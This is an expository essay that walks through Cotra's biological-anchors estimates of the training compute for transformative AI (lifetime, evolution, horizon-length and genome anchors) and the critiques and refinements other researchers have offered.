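Natural selection took hundreds of millions of years to produce the human brain, and a person's brain then learns for about thirty years. If engineers' methods are about as efficient as one of these processes, training a human-level system should take about as much computation as that process did. That is about $10^{24}$ FLOP for a lifetime and about $10^{41}$ FLOP for evolution. Neither estimate requires a theory of how large a model should be or how much data it needs.

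### One human lifetime

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, allows a billion seconds, or about 32 years, for an intelligent person to grow from infancy to peak productivity. She takes the brain's rate from Carlsmith's work, which gives

$$10^{15}\ \text{FLOP/s} \times 10^{9}\ \text{s} = 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

Almost all the uncertainty comes from the brain's rate of computation. Carlsmith's plausible range of $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP/s gives lifetime totals of $10^{22}$ to $10^{26}$ FLOP. GPT-3's training compute falls within that range, and Grok 4's, at $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, is above it. GPT-4's training used about twenty times the central lifetime estimate of $10^{24}$ FLOP, but the model still fell short of doing nearly all the cognitive work of a skilled human, so that estimate looks too low for the algorithms now in use.

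Cotra expected as much. She put the median at about a thousand lifetimes, or $10^{27}$ FLOP, for several reasons.

Artificial neural networks need far more experience than people do. A person would need about a hundred lifetimes to read GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens. AlphaStar trained on 10,000 lifetimes of experience, and OpenAI Five, which plays the video game *Dota 2*, trained on 200. None of these systems was transformative, and Cotra saw no reason to expect a transformative one to need much less data.

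She also expected the model to need about ten times the brain's FLOP/s. Training compute grows with roughly the square of model size, so a model that much larger would add about two orders of magnitude.

She also drew on a brief comparison of human inventions with their natural counterparts by Paul Christiano, one of her technical advisers. The inventions tended to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run and cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. A lifetime of learning seemed to her more like making a brain than running one, so she thought the larger ratio applied.

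Finally, babies may be born with knowledge from evolution, such as what faces look like, how languages are built and how objects move. Engineers would have to find out how to build this knowledge into a model, or use extra computation to train the model to learn it.

Cotra says she settled on a factor of a thousand "somewhat arbitrarily". Her distribution around it has a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude, with a long tail towards higher values. She gave the hypothesis a probability of 5 percent, partly because it implied that a company could probably have trained a transformative model by 2020 for between 30 million and a billion dollars, and none had. Training runs have since come near her median. Grok 4 used half of $10^{27}$ FLOP, and its newer algorithms bring it closer than that figure suggests, because her median assumes the algorithms of 2020.

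She thought the most likely way for the hypothesis to be true was a model that runs on only $10^{11}$ to $10^{12}$ FLOP/s and learns from feedback that arrives within seconds. She considered such a small model quite unlikely because it would have to be much more efficient than the brain. Language models have turned out to resemble this. GPT-3 needs about $10^{12}$ FLOP/s to run at the pace of human speech, and it gets feedback on every token during training. This route therefore looks less strange than it did in 2020, though the resemblance doesn't show whether such a model can become transformative.

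### If the algorithm were the brain's own

Most of Cotra's adjustments depend on the learning algorithm. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021), Steven Byrnes supposes that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm fundamentally unlike today's neural networks, that people could understand it, and that nobody has worked it out yet. He doesn't entirely believe these assumptions and offers no evidence for them there, but he argues that if they hold, the thousandfold adjustment is a mistake.

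A brain-like algorithm would presumably learn from about as much experience as a brain does, so the amount of data existing networks need is irrelevant. The argument about companies also fails, because no company can use an algorithm that nobody has discovered.

Byrnes also thinks the comparison with other technologies counts the same inefficiency twice. At $5 \times 10^9$ FLOP per joule, his rough figure for existing hardware, simulating a brain at $10^{15}$ FLOP/s takes 200 kilowatts. A brain uses 20 watts, so the computer already uses 10,000 times as much power. Multiplying by another thousand because human artifacts are generally worse than natural ones would give 200 megawatts, which makes no sense.

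He expects the right factor to be well below 1, because running an algorithm directly should take much less computation than modelling the parts that carry it out. Counting a chip's transistors overstates its computation for much the same reason. For example, some circuits of about 30 neurons do little more than send a wave of activity round in a loop, and a programmer could replace one with a single line of code that computes a sine.

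The double-counting argument depends on its assumptions. Carlsmith's conversion covers the computation needed to do the brain's work on a chip with the right software. Cotra's extra factor is mostly an allowance for worse software, and existing networks may well need that allowance. Byrnes removes the factor by assuming that engineers have the brain's own algorithm. He also leaves aside the knowledge babies are born with.

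His case therefore gives little evidence about what current methods need, but it shows how far a discovery could lower the requirement. He thought there was more than a 25 percent chance that, given the algorithm, full training would cost under 10 million dollars. Training could also take much less than thirty years. AlphaStar's hardware did $10^{23}$ FLOP in 14 days, so it could do $10^{24}$ in 140 days, processing about 80 seconds of experience every second, provided the new algorithm could run in parallel on as many chips.

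### Ranking brains and networks together

Jacob Cannell made a broader claim in 2022. He argued that the capability of the best brains and artificial networks tracks the total computation spent on training them. For an animal, that means everything its brain computes while growing up. He listed 17 brains, parts of brains and networks, including these eight:

| System | Operations in training or growing up | What it does |
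|---|---|---|
| Nematode *C. elegans* | $10^{11}$ | lives as a roundworm |
| Honeybee | $10^{17}$ | flies, forages and navigates |
| AlexNet (2012) | $5 \times 10^{17}$ | classifies images |
| Cat | $2 \times 10^{21}$ | ambushes prey, plays, explores |
| Raven | $2 \times 10^{22}$ | uses tools and plans |
| VPT (2022) | $5 \times 10^{22}$ | plays Minecraft |
| GPT-3 (2020) | $3 \times 10^{23}$ | handles many language tasks |
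| Human | $10^{25}$ | general intelligence |

The order looks sensible, but much of it depends on how he converts brain activity into machine operations. For the animals, he multiplies the number of synapses by 100 operations a second and by the time to maturity. A honeybee has about $10^9$ synapses and matures in about $10^6$ seconds, which gives $10^{17}$. He acknowledges that real synapses receive about one spike a second on average, but he treats each of these sparse operations as worth about 100 of the dense ones that networks use. At Carlsmith's low figure of one FLOP per spike, every animal's total in the table drops by a factor of 100, and the human brain falls to $10^{23}$, below GPT-3. The order within each group stays the same, but the animals' positions relative to the networks change, and those positions were the interesting part of the claim.

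Cannell says he chose the entries semi-randomly, by rough importance, and well before doing any calculations. He says hundreds more entries would give the same result, but he doesn't show them. He ranked the systems by imagining how a committee of experts would score their intelligence, so the judgments are his own, and some are guesses at what most people would say. He concedes that most of the networks do such different jobs that comparing them directly is mostly meaningless. Where he does compare a network with an animal, the amounts of computation match only loosely. He puts VPT somewhere between a cat and a raven, although it used 25 times the cat's computation and more than twice the raven's.

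Whales are a harder case because the long-finned pilot whale may have more synapses than a human. Cannell answers that the whale matures faster and that the open ocean gives it little to learn from and few chances to use tools. He may be right, but the second explanation concerns the whale's environment rather than its computation. He also lists mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which took $5 \times 10^{28}$ operations and produced no learning. So at most, computation sets a limit on capability. Even that limit is hard to infer from the table, since newer networks had better algorithms as well as more compute.

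Cannell's forecast is easier to test. He expected AI roughly as capable as humans between 2026 and 2032, with a 75 percent chance of it by 2032. He expected the first training runs to come near the brain's total at the start of that period, and most large projects to have passed it by the end. Training runs reached the total early. GPT-4 used $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in 2023, and Grok 4 used 50 times his figure for a human. Cannell allowed that new algorithms might be needed as well, so a shortfall in 2026 doesn't refute him. But he also thought that compute is unlikely to limit a project that has several orders of magnitude more of it than a brain gets, and that finding algorithms is rarely the main constraint. If runs of $10^{28}$ FLOP or more still fall well short of human generality in 2032, at least one of these two claims will have been wrong.

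### Every nervous system since the first

A person starts learning with a brain that evolution has already designed. The lifetime anchor assumes that engineers can find an equally good starting point with little computation, while the evolution anchor assumes that they will need as much computation as evolution's whole search.

To estimate how much computation that search took, Cotra multiplies the time since the first neurons by the computation all nervous systems together perform in a typical second. Nearly all animals have neurons, so she dates the first neurons to when animals split from other complex life, about 600 million years ago (roughly $10^{16}$ seconds).

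For the second number she uses nematodes, the tiny worms that include *C. elegans*. Between $10^{20}$ and $10^{22}$ of them are alive today. She assumes about 10,000 FLOP/s for each, which for $10^{21}$ worms makes $10^{25}$ FLOP/s. The seven billion humans alive when she wrote come to nearly as much, about $7 \times 10^{24}$, but for most of history there were very few people or none. She therefore treats the average ancestor as something like a nematode, in a population of $10^{21}$:

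$$10^{16}\ \text{s} \times 10^{21}\ \text{animals} \times 10^{4}\ \text{FLOP/s} = 10^{41}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

Cotra's total is 200 trillion times the training compute of Grok 4, and almost all of it comes from very simple animals. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, put the human population before farming at under ten million. Ten million people at $10^{15}$ FLOP/s each would perform $10^{36}$ FLOP over three million years, a hundred-thousandth of Cotra's total.

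Shulman and Bostrom had made their own estimate by counting neurons. They assumed that each of the world's $10^{19}$ insects has as many neurons as a fruit fly, which they considered generous, and added a factor of ten for other animals, making $10^{25}$ neurons. They estimated that a computer would need $10^{31}$ to $10^{44}$ FLOP/s to simulate a billion years of these neurons' activity in one year. Over the year, that comes to between $3 \times 10^{38}$ and $3 \times 10^{51}$ FLOP, though the inputs they list imply a low end nearer $3 \times 10^{41}$. Nearly all of the spread comes from uncertainty about how much detail to simulate in each neuron, which also makes estimates of the human brain's computation so uncertain.

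### The missing environment

Animals' brains respond to their environment, so rerunning evolution on a computer would require simulating that environment too. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, argues that $10^{41}$ is an underestimate because it leaves this out, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. Running DeepMind's Go program requires simulating a board as well as running a network, and the environment needed to rerun evolution would be vastly more complicated than a board.

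Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, estimated the compute needed for some ways to simulate the environment. Running the hardware for one copy of Minecraft over all that time would take about $5 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, and running a machine built to simulate the atmosphere would take $4 \times 10^{29}$. Both are negligible next to $10^{41}$. They also report a blogger's estimate of $10^{60}$ FLOP for simulating every relevant atom, which makes the very optimistic assumption of one FLOP per atom per second.

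One copy of Minecraft could not hold $10^{21}$ worms, so the low figures aren't very reassuring. A reader of Sempere's post suggested a better test. If the neurons take $10^{25}$ FLOP for each simulated second, another $4 \times 10^{24}$ for the environment would hardly change the total. That is about $10^{10}$ FLOP/s per square metre of the Earth's surface, or roughly a high-end graphics card for every 10-by-10-metre plot. This might well be enough for a detailed world, but it is only 4,000 FLOP/s per worm. If simulating the environment took $10^{11}$ FLOP/s for each worm, the total would rise to $10^{48}$ FLOP.

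So the size of the error depends mostly on how detailed a world the simplest animals need. Cotra assumed that running the model would take more compute than running its environment, which is clearly true when the environment is only text or video. Shulman and Bostrom add that engineers would have no reason to copy nature closely. An artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning could need less computation than a realistic one and also select for intelligence faster. This is plausible, but intelligence is known to have evolved only in the natural environment. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to work out the least detailed world that would be sufficient, and gave up partly for this reason.

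### An estimate from sunlight

Energy offers a way to include the environment without simulating it. Ahuja and Schmidt describe a calculation by Ege Erdil that treats the whole Earth as a computer powered by the Sun. He starts with an energy budget of $4 \times 10^{24}$ joules a year. By Landauer's principle, that could erase about $10^{47}$ bits a year at 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of deep space. He then makes these deductions:

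- two orders of magnitude because the Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin
- two to three because each FLOP probably took evolution 100 to 1,000 bit erasures
- four to five because physical systems don't operate at Landauer's limit
- two to three because most of the energy did nothing for evolution.

This leaves about $10^{36}$ FLOP a year, or $10^{45}$ over a billion years. Cotra's figure for the evolution anchor is $10^{41}$, though some retellings give it as $10^{45}$.

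Ahuja and Schmidt replaced Landauer's limit with the efficiency of a human. They reasoned that people get more computation out of a joule than the Earth as a whole does, so the result should be an upper bound. They got $2 \times 10^{40}$ FLOP using the energy a person eats, and $6 \times 10^{40}$ FLOP using only the energy the brain consumes. Both are close to Cotra's figure.

The agreement is not very strong evidence. A brain that does $10^{15}$ FLOP/s on 20 watts performs $5 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, Erdil's energy budget would yield $2 \times 10^{47}$ FLOP over a billion years, about three million times their higher bound. Their bounds must therefore rest on further large deductions, presumably for energy that never reached a nervous system, and these are much harder to estimate than the Sun's output. Their estimate and Cotra's also both use Carlsmith's figure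 for the brain. An energy budget doesn't settle Sempere's objection either, as Ahuja and Schmidt recognize, because simulating a physical process can take more energy than the process itself.

### Whether Earth was lucky

Everything so far assumes that a second run of evolution would also produce intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom question that assumption. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in $10^{1000}$ planets with life, the inhabitants of that planet would still look back and see that evolution had produced them, as every evolved civilization must. If Earth was extraordinarily lucky, a rerun using the same $10^{41}$ FLOP would almost certainly fail.

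How to correct for this depends on an unsettled question in philosophy. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random sample from all observers of some kind, such as all evolved intelligent beings. All such beings find that evolution worked for them, whether it was easy or hard, so our existence is no evidence either way. The self-indication assumption adds that people should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. Easy evolution would produce vastly more observers like us, so it wins by a factor of up to $10^{1000}$, whatever the fossils show. (The same principle makes it certain that the world contains infinitely many observers like us, if there was any chance of it to begin with. Many people take that as a reason to distrust it.)

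Anyone who rejects the self-indication assumption has to look for evidence that our own existence doesn't guarantee. One kind is an ability that evolved more than once, since our existence guarantees only that it evolved in our own lineage. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses developed memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows and elephants also became clever independently. These cases make it unlikely that getting from the first nervous systems to fairly complex brains took extraordinary luck. They leave open whether it took such luck for nervous systems to evolve at all, or for intelligence to rise from a crow's level to a human's.

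The timing of evolution gives another clue. Suppose that intelligence required several hard steps in sequence, each of which would usually take longer than the planet stays habitable. The chance of completing $n$ such steps within a time $t$ is proportional to $t^n$, so with many steps the few successful planets should mostly succeed near the deadline. Humans arrived about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, with perhaps 1.1 billion years left. If there were seven hard steps, only about

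$$\left(\frac{4.5}{5.6}\right)^{7} \approx 0.2$$

of the planets that succeed would do so this early. Hundreds of hard steps are therefore very unlikely, and more than one since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees is too. A handful remains quite possible.

Ahuja and Schmidt report that Erdil put the resulting correction at no more than six orders of magnitude, which would raise the anchor to at most $10^{47}$. He used a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which an expanding civilization arises on about one planet in $10^{20}$. With six hard steps, running evolution about 2,000 times as long raises the chance of success by a factor of $10^{20}$, so one longer run can replace $10^{20}$ short ones. Erdil also argues that no correction is needed if the abilities that matter for general intelligence all appeared within the last ten million years, since hard steps in Hanson's model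 come hundreds of millions of years apart.

### Improving on natural selection

The considerations so far mostly raise the estimate, but natural selection was not directed at producing intelligence, so a search that was could need less computation. Cotra notes that a species' population depends on what its environment can support, and was probably far larger than an efficient search would need. Whether an animal survived and bred was also a noisy test of how good its brain was. Shulman and Bostrom add that much of selection acted on other traits, such as immune systems that had to keep evolving against parasites, and that evolution kept producing mutations that had always been lethal. In dangerous environments, an animal that learned well often died before it could benefit.

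They suggest that avoiding this waste could save 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude, but say they have no good basis for choosing among these. The largest saving is plausible only when applied to the top of their range. Reducing Cotra's $10^{41}$ FLOP by 25 orders of magnitude would leave $10^{16}$ FLOP, which an RTX 4090 could do in about two minutes.

Existing systems suggest that human-level AI could take far less computation than evolution did. Cotra points out that AlphaStar's training used less computation than all the nervous systems on Earth perform in a second. If gradient descent were no better than natural selection, AlphaStar should be no more capable than the first jellyfish-like animals. By the same count, GPT-4's training amounts to about two seconds of evolution. The comparison doesn't carry over directly to general intelligence, because these systems learned particular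 skills and GPT-4 learned from text written by people, whom evolution had already produced. It is still strong evidence that researchers don't need to repeat most of evolution's search.

Cotra nevertheless left her median at $10^{41}$. She wanted to make up for computation she had left out, such as simulating the DNA of early animals, and she had spent less time on this hypothesis than on any other. Her distribution has a long tail towards lower values, and she treated the anchor mainly as a loose upper bound. She thought there was about a 10 percent chance that 2020 algorithms would need more computation than the evolution anchor allows, and considered 25 percent defensible.

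## Training a neural network the size of a brain

The estimates that Cotra trusted most lie between the computation of one lifetime and that of all evolution. She imagined scaling up the kind of neural network researchers were training in 2020 until it did about as much computation per second as a human brain. She then used scaling laws to estimate how much training data it would need. She gave this approach 65 percent of her probability, split among three versions that differ in how long it takes for the network to get useful feedback.

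Her formula is

$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}.$$

$F$ is the computation the model does per subjective second. A subjective second is the amount of data a person takes in each second, which for reading is three or four words. $F$ therefore doesn't depend on hardware speed. For example, a model that runs at 1,000 times the brain's FLOP/s and reads 3,000 to 4,000 words a second has about the same $F$ as a person.

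A model with $P$ parameters needs $KP^{\alpha}$ data points, where $K$ and $\alpha$ are constants that Cotra estimated from theory and existing models. The effective horizon length, $H$, is the number of subjective seconds in each data point.

Cotra's formula generalizes the $6ND$ rule for language models, in which each data point is one token. Here a data point can be a token, a conversation or a year of experience, and the model has to run for its full length. The formula has no separate factor for the backward pass, which roughly triples training compute, but a factor of three is small compared with the other uncertainties.

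### How large the model would be

Cotra put $F$ at about $10^{16}$ FLOP per subjective second, ten times her central estimate for the brain, because she expected 2020 designs to be somewhat less efficient than the brain.

To convert $F$ into a number of parameters, she needed to know how often a model uses each one. Typical networks do 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter in each forward pass. She thought 0.1 to 10 forward passes a second would be enough to keep up with a person. People speak about 2.5 words a second and read about 4, so a model that handles one token per pass needs only a few passes a second. Human reaction times of 100 to 250 milliseconds suggest 4 to 10 passes a second. If parameters are like synapses, the brain's firing rates suggest 0.1 to 2.

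Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model with $F = 10^{16}$ would have between $10^{13}$ and $10^{17}$ parameters. Cotra expected researchers to aim for the lower part of that range, because a model with fewer parameters needs less data. She divided $F$ by about 30 and got a central value of $P = 3 \times 10^{14}$, which is within the range of estimates for the number of synapses in the brain.

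On this scale, the best models of 2020 should have been much less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees. Cotra thought this was "not obviously inconsistent" with what they could do. One reader disagreed in a discussion of *Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines*, a shorter reworking of her report. He thought the GPT models' performance suggested that human-level AI needs only about $10^{13}$ FLOP/s. A thousandfold reduction in $F$ would also reduce $P$ a thousandfold, and the total by a factor of about 250,000.

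### How many data points it would need

Cotra's central value for $\alpha$ was about 0.8, which means that a model with twice the parameters needs about 1.7 times the data. In a worked example she set $K$ to 1,700. With these values, a model with $3 \times 10^{14}$ parameters needs

$$1700 \times (3 \times 10^{14})^{0.8} \approx 6.5 \times 10^{14}$$

data points, or about two for every parameter. *EfficientLLM* (2025) gives about the same ratio for GPT-3.

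The exponent $\alpha$ is hard to measure. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, studied networks that learn by acting and receiving rewards. They found that the best model size grew as compute raised to a power between about 0.4 and 0.8, depending on the task. Since compute is roughly model size times data, this corresponds to values of $\alpha$ between 1.5 and 0.25. They warn against taking these exponents literally, because they used one learning-rate schedule for runs of every length. They think careful measurement might show that model size and data should grow at the same rate everywhere, which would make $\alpha$ equal to 1.

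*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, by a researcher at Epoch AI, also favours an exponent of 1, while acknowledging that published measurements vary widely. Starting from GPT-3's 300 billion tokens and 175 billion parameters, an exponent of 0.3 gives about $3 \times 10^{12}$ data points for a model with $3 \times 10^{14}$ parameters, and an exponent of 1.6 gives about $4 \times 10^{16}$. This range of four orders of magnitude is still large, but it is much smaller than the more than 15 that a reader of the post worried the same exponents would produce, because any such law also has to fit the models people have already trained.

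### Effective horizon length

A model learns by making small changes to its parameters and keeping the ones that help. Cotra defined the effective horizon length as the average amount of data a model has to process to tell, with a given confidence, whether a small change made it better or worse. This length is about one token for predicting the next token, and Epoch AI suggests it might be the length of a sentence for answering a true-or-false question about that sentence. Someone balancing a pole on their hand can tell in less than a second whether they are doing it well, but someone running a company may have to wait months or years.

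AI Futures Project's *Beyond the Last Horizon* traces the discussion of AI "horizons" back to this definition. People now often use "horizon" to mean the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, which is a different quantity. A system trained entirely on short data points might still complete long tasks.

Cotra assumed that the amount of training data grows in proportion to the effective horizon length. Hilton and colleagues tested a version of this. They trained networks to label handwritten digits, with an immediate reward for each correct label. They made the learning algorithm treat each reward as a possible result of earlier labels too, up to about 256 steps back. The earlier labels had nothing to do with the reward, so counting them only added noise.

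In theory, the variance of the gradient should then have a fixed part and a part proportional to the horizon. If the variance doubles, averaging over twice as many examples can cancel the extra noise, so the number of examples needed should also have a fixed part and a part proportional to the horizon. The results mostly fit this linear relationship, though less well for short horizons and large networks. Doubling a long horizon therefore roughly doubles the number of examples needed, but doubling a very short one may change it little.

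The digits were independent of one another, and the network didn't have to explore to learn which actions led to rewards. Exploration could make a real long-horizon task much harder than this experiment suggests. The video game *Dota 2*, a more realistic task, provides some evidence. To use compute efficiently, a model of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on the game as on the digits. Longer horizons are a plausible explanation, but the experiments don't isolate their effect from the other differences between the tasks.

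### Three horizons, three estimates

Cotra considered any $H$ from one subjective second to about 32 subjective years plausible. She split this span into three ranges of three orders of magnitude each, and treated every order of magnitude within a range as equally likely. The last column below gives the number of data points, calculated by dividing her median training compute by $10^{16}$ and by the median horizon.

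| Version | Range of $H$ | Median $H$ | Median training compute (FLOP) | Implied data points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | $10^{31}$ | $3 \times 10^{13}$ |
| Medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days | 8.8 hours | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | $10^{14}$ |
| Long horizon | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | $10^{38}$ | $3 \times 10^{14}$ |

Every row uses the same scaling law, so the number of data points should also be the same. The differences are probably due to rounding. Medians of $3 \times 10^{31}$, $3 \times 10^{34}$ and $3 \times 10^{37}$ would imply $10^{14}$ data points in each row. Epoch AI's summary gives $10^{32}$ and $10^{37}$ for the short and long versions, which would fit these medians rounded in the opposite direction.

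Even $10^{14}$ is less than the $6.5 \times 10^{14}$ from the formula. This isn't necessarily an error, because Cotra combined whole probability distributions, and the median of a product need not equal the product of the medians. Here the exponent is uncertain, and a model with a high $F$ also has a high $P$.

At 32 seconds of experience each, $10^{14}$ data points come to about 100 million years, 250 times AlphaStar's 400,000 years of *StarCraft*. At a year each, they come to 100 trillion years. Cotra expected that a long-horizon training run would need thousands of forward passes a second, because training at human speed would take too long.

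$H$ was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty. Its plausible values span nine orders of magnitude, and the total is proportional to it. The brain's rate of computation is less uncertain, but it affects the total through both $F$ and $P$. A tenfold increase in $F$ raises the total about 63-fold, so Carlsmith's range of four orders of magnitude for the brain becomes about seven in the total. Neuroscience gives some evidence about the brain's rate, but to estimate $H$, Cotra had to reason about training methods that nobody had tried at scale.

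### Why training might need long horizons

Cotra's argument for long horizons starts from the fact that neural networks need far more practice than people do. She thought a transformative model would need to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person, because it would have to take over a wide range of jobs or do research in areas its training data didn't cover.

Gradient descent applies the same simple kind of update to every data point, whereas people can reason about what a particular experience should teach them. Researchers had used it for decades without making it dramatically more efficient, so Cotra doubted that they could design by hand a learning algorithm as efficient as a person's. She thought they would more likely use gradient descent to find a model that has its own, better way of learning, an approach called meta-learning.

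Natural selection seems to have done something like meta-learning. If one of two similar brains learned better, the difference could affect selection only after the animals had lived for much of a generation, typically months or years. Cotra took this as a reason to expect meta-learning to need horizons of similar length.

She imagined training many copies of a model to compete and cooperate in rich simulated worlds, in episodes lasting several subjective years. Alternatively, a model could spend a few subjective years writing a novel or trying to prove a theorem, and a person could then judge the result.

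To see whether the idea fitted the evidence, she estimated the cost of training a model to learn unfamiliar video games as fast as a person does. That takes people hours, so she set $H$ to one hour. She guessed that the model would have to be larger than a bee's brain but smaller than a mouse's, with at least $3 \times 10^{9}$ parameters and $10^{11}$ FLOP per subjective second:

$$3600 \times 10^{11} \times 1700 \times (3 \times 10^{9})^{0.8} \approx 2 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

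This would have cost about $200 million in 2020, so she wasn't surprised that nobody had done it. GPT-3 could learn some tasks from a few examples in its prompt, but mostly ones that a person could do in under a minute from the description alone. The lack of such a model is consistent with her theory, but also with the theory that gradient descent can't produce one, however much anyone spends.

### Ways to shorten the horizon

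Cotra also gave several reasons why training might avoid long horizons. A human overseer who knows what tends to work can reward good steps immediately, much as parents praise children for brushing their teeth long before the benefit shows. A model can also learn by imitating experts, who already consider distant consequences when they act.

Developers could also train a model to take short steps of reasoning, have it chain many of them together to reach a decision, and then train it to produce that decision directly. This would turn what looks like a long-horizon problem into a series of short ones. DeepMind's AlphaZero used a similar method for board games.

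Some skills may extend to longer tasks without extra training. A model that learns the rules of addition on short numbers may be able to add numbers of any length. Other long-horizon skills may be simple enough to learn from very few examples. Cotra describes a simulated creature with a complicated body that gets a reward only after moving left for 10,000 steps. The hard part is learning to move at all, and the creature gets feedback on that quickly. Going left is so simple to learn that it takes very few examples, even though each one lasts 10,000 steps. The average horizon could therefore be much closer to 1 step than to 10,000.

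OpenAI Five showed something like this in practice. A game of *Dota 2* lasts about 20 minutes, but OpenAI trained the system with a horizon of only about two minutes. Its fast combat made up for its mediocre strategy.

Cotra thought short-horizon training could be enough to automate, or greatly speed up, more than 5 percent of the work people do. For customer service, developers could train a model on general text, then on transcripts of calls, and finally on people's ratings of its answers. A call lasts a few minutes, but she expected the effective horizon to be shorter, because much of the training would teach the model to produce sensible English, with feedback on every token.

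She thought such methods would need years of work and be more practical in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* suggests that shorter horizons may deserve more weight, because researchers have often turned long-horizon problems into short-horizon ones. The main example is language models, which learn mostly by predicting one token at a time.

That post casts doubt on using horizon length for estimates at all. Someone learning to run a company gets a lot of useful feedback well before the annual results, but nobody knows how to break the job into parts and measure the horizon of each. Even well-resourced teams have mismeasured simpler scaling laws. The author calls this conclusion weak, and accepts Cotra's approach of spreading probability over a wide range as long as no one claims to know $H$ precisely.

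### Mixing short and long data points

Any realistic training run would mix horizons, so $H$ is an average. Cotra had heard different views on how long that average would be. If predicting what comes next teaches a model nearly everything, the average stays short. But if even 1 percent of the data points have to last a year, the average is at least 3.7 days, however short the rest are.

She also considered a mixture in which the number of data points falls steadily as they get longer. A fraction $q$ goes to the shortest timescale, the same fraction of what is left goes to the next, and so on. If each timescale is ten times the one before, from one second to a billion, and the longest gets whatever remains, the average is

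$$H = \sum_{n=0}^{8} q(1-q)^n\,10^n + (1-q)^9\,10^9\ \text{seconds}.$$

With $q = 0.8$ this is about 15 minutes, and with $q = 0.2$ it is about 4.4 years. All else being equal, the second mixture takes about 150,000 times as much compute.

The result is so sensitive to $q$ because each step up makes a data point ten times as long. If the number of data points falls by less than a factor of ten at each step, the longest ones dominate the average. With $q = 0.8$ the number falls only fivefold. One data point in two million then lasts the full 32 years, and these account for more than half of the total experience. With $q = 0.9$ the average would be about nine seconds. Nobody can estimate $q$ well enough to choose between these figures.

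### The genome anchor

Cotra's genome anchor keeps $F$ at $10^{16}$ and assumes a long horizon, but it greatly reduces the number of parameters. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, so she gives the model $7.5 \times 10^{8}$ parameters. The anchor is based on the idea that evolution selected among compact genomes with instructions for growing a large brain, rather than setting each synapse separately, and that researchers might be able to do the same.

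She assumed horizons of 1 to 32 years and used the same scaling law, which gave a median of about $3 \times 10^{33}$ FLOP. Dividing this by the compute per data point gives about two billion data points, or two or three per parameter. The estimate is about 30,000 times lower than the one for a long-horizon network, because a model with so few parameters needs far fewer examples.

She doubted that researchers could soon build such a model. It would do millions of operations per parameter for every subjective second, whereas ordinary networks do at most about a hundred per forward pass. Designing it would probably take detailed knowledge of how genes shape a brain, or an equally good substitute. An architecture that did so much with so few parameters would also save a lot of training compute, so if it were easy to find, researchers would probably already be using it. Even if they found one,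 gradient descent might not work well on it.

She found the genome more plausible as a guide to how many long data points an ordinary network needs. Most of the training could then use short data points, and only roughly a billion would have to last for years. For a network with $3 \times 10^{14}$ parameters and $10^{14}$ data points, the total of $3 \times 10^{33}$ FLOP corresponds to an average horizon of a little under an hour.

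Her main evidence against both versions came from mice, whose genome is about as large as a human's. If genome size determines the number of long data points, a model about as large as a mouse's brain should be able to learn how to learn video games from $7.5 \times 10^{8}$ hour-long examples. At $10^{11}$ FLOP per subjective second, that takes about $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, which would have cost between 2 and 3 million dollars. Researchers had tried meta-learning, and none had produced such a model. Its absence is better evidence than the absence of the 200-million-dollar model, since several companies could easily have paid for the smaller one. The argument still depends on her guess about how large the model has to be.

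### Combining the estimates

Cotra then gave each hypothesis a probability that it best described the minimum compute needed with the algorithms and architectures of 2020.

| Hypothesis | Median training compute (FLOP) | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | $10^{31}$ | 20% |
| Genome anchor | $3 \times 10^{33}$ | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30% |
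| Long-horizon network | $10^{38}$ | 15% |
| Evolution anchor | $10^{41}$ | 10% |
| None of them | above the evolution anchor | 10% |

She treated the long-horizon network as a cautious default. It assumes a model ten times the brain's size, an ordinary architecture, an ordinary scaling law and no way to avoid training over long horizons. She thought there was an 80 percent chance that this much compute or less would be enough. She found it plausible that someone might put the chance as low as a third, but not much lower. More compute could be needed if gradient descent kept getting stuck on bad solutions, or if the model or its training data had to be much larger than she expected.

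She gave medium horizons the most weight because she thought the available shortcuts could plausibly reduce a horizon of several months by two or three orders of magnitude. Reducing it to seconds or minutes would take five or six. She still gave short horizons 20 percent, partly because several researchers had told her that learning to predict what happens next might account for most of the compute used in training.

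She had argued against the lifetime anchor that if a transformative model were cheap to train, some company would already have trained one, and she applied the same argument to every distribution. She ruled out requirements below $10^{23}$ FLOP, the amount used to train AlphaStar for about a million dollars, and did not reduce the probability of any above $10^{27}$ FLOP. Between the two, the reduction shrank steadily with each order of magnitude, so a requirement of $10^{25}$ FLOP kept about half of its probability.

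This cut-off removed about 30 percent of the lifetime anchor's distribution and raised its median from $10^{27}$ to $10^{28}$ FLOP. It removed about 10 percent of the short-horizon network's distribution and less than 5 percent of each of the others. The cut-off depends on the assumption that companies would have recognized the opportunity, and few of them were looking for it in 2020.

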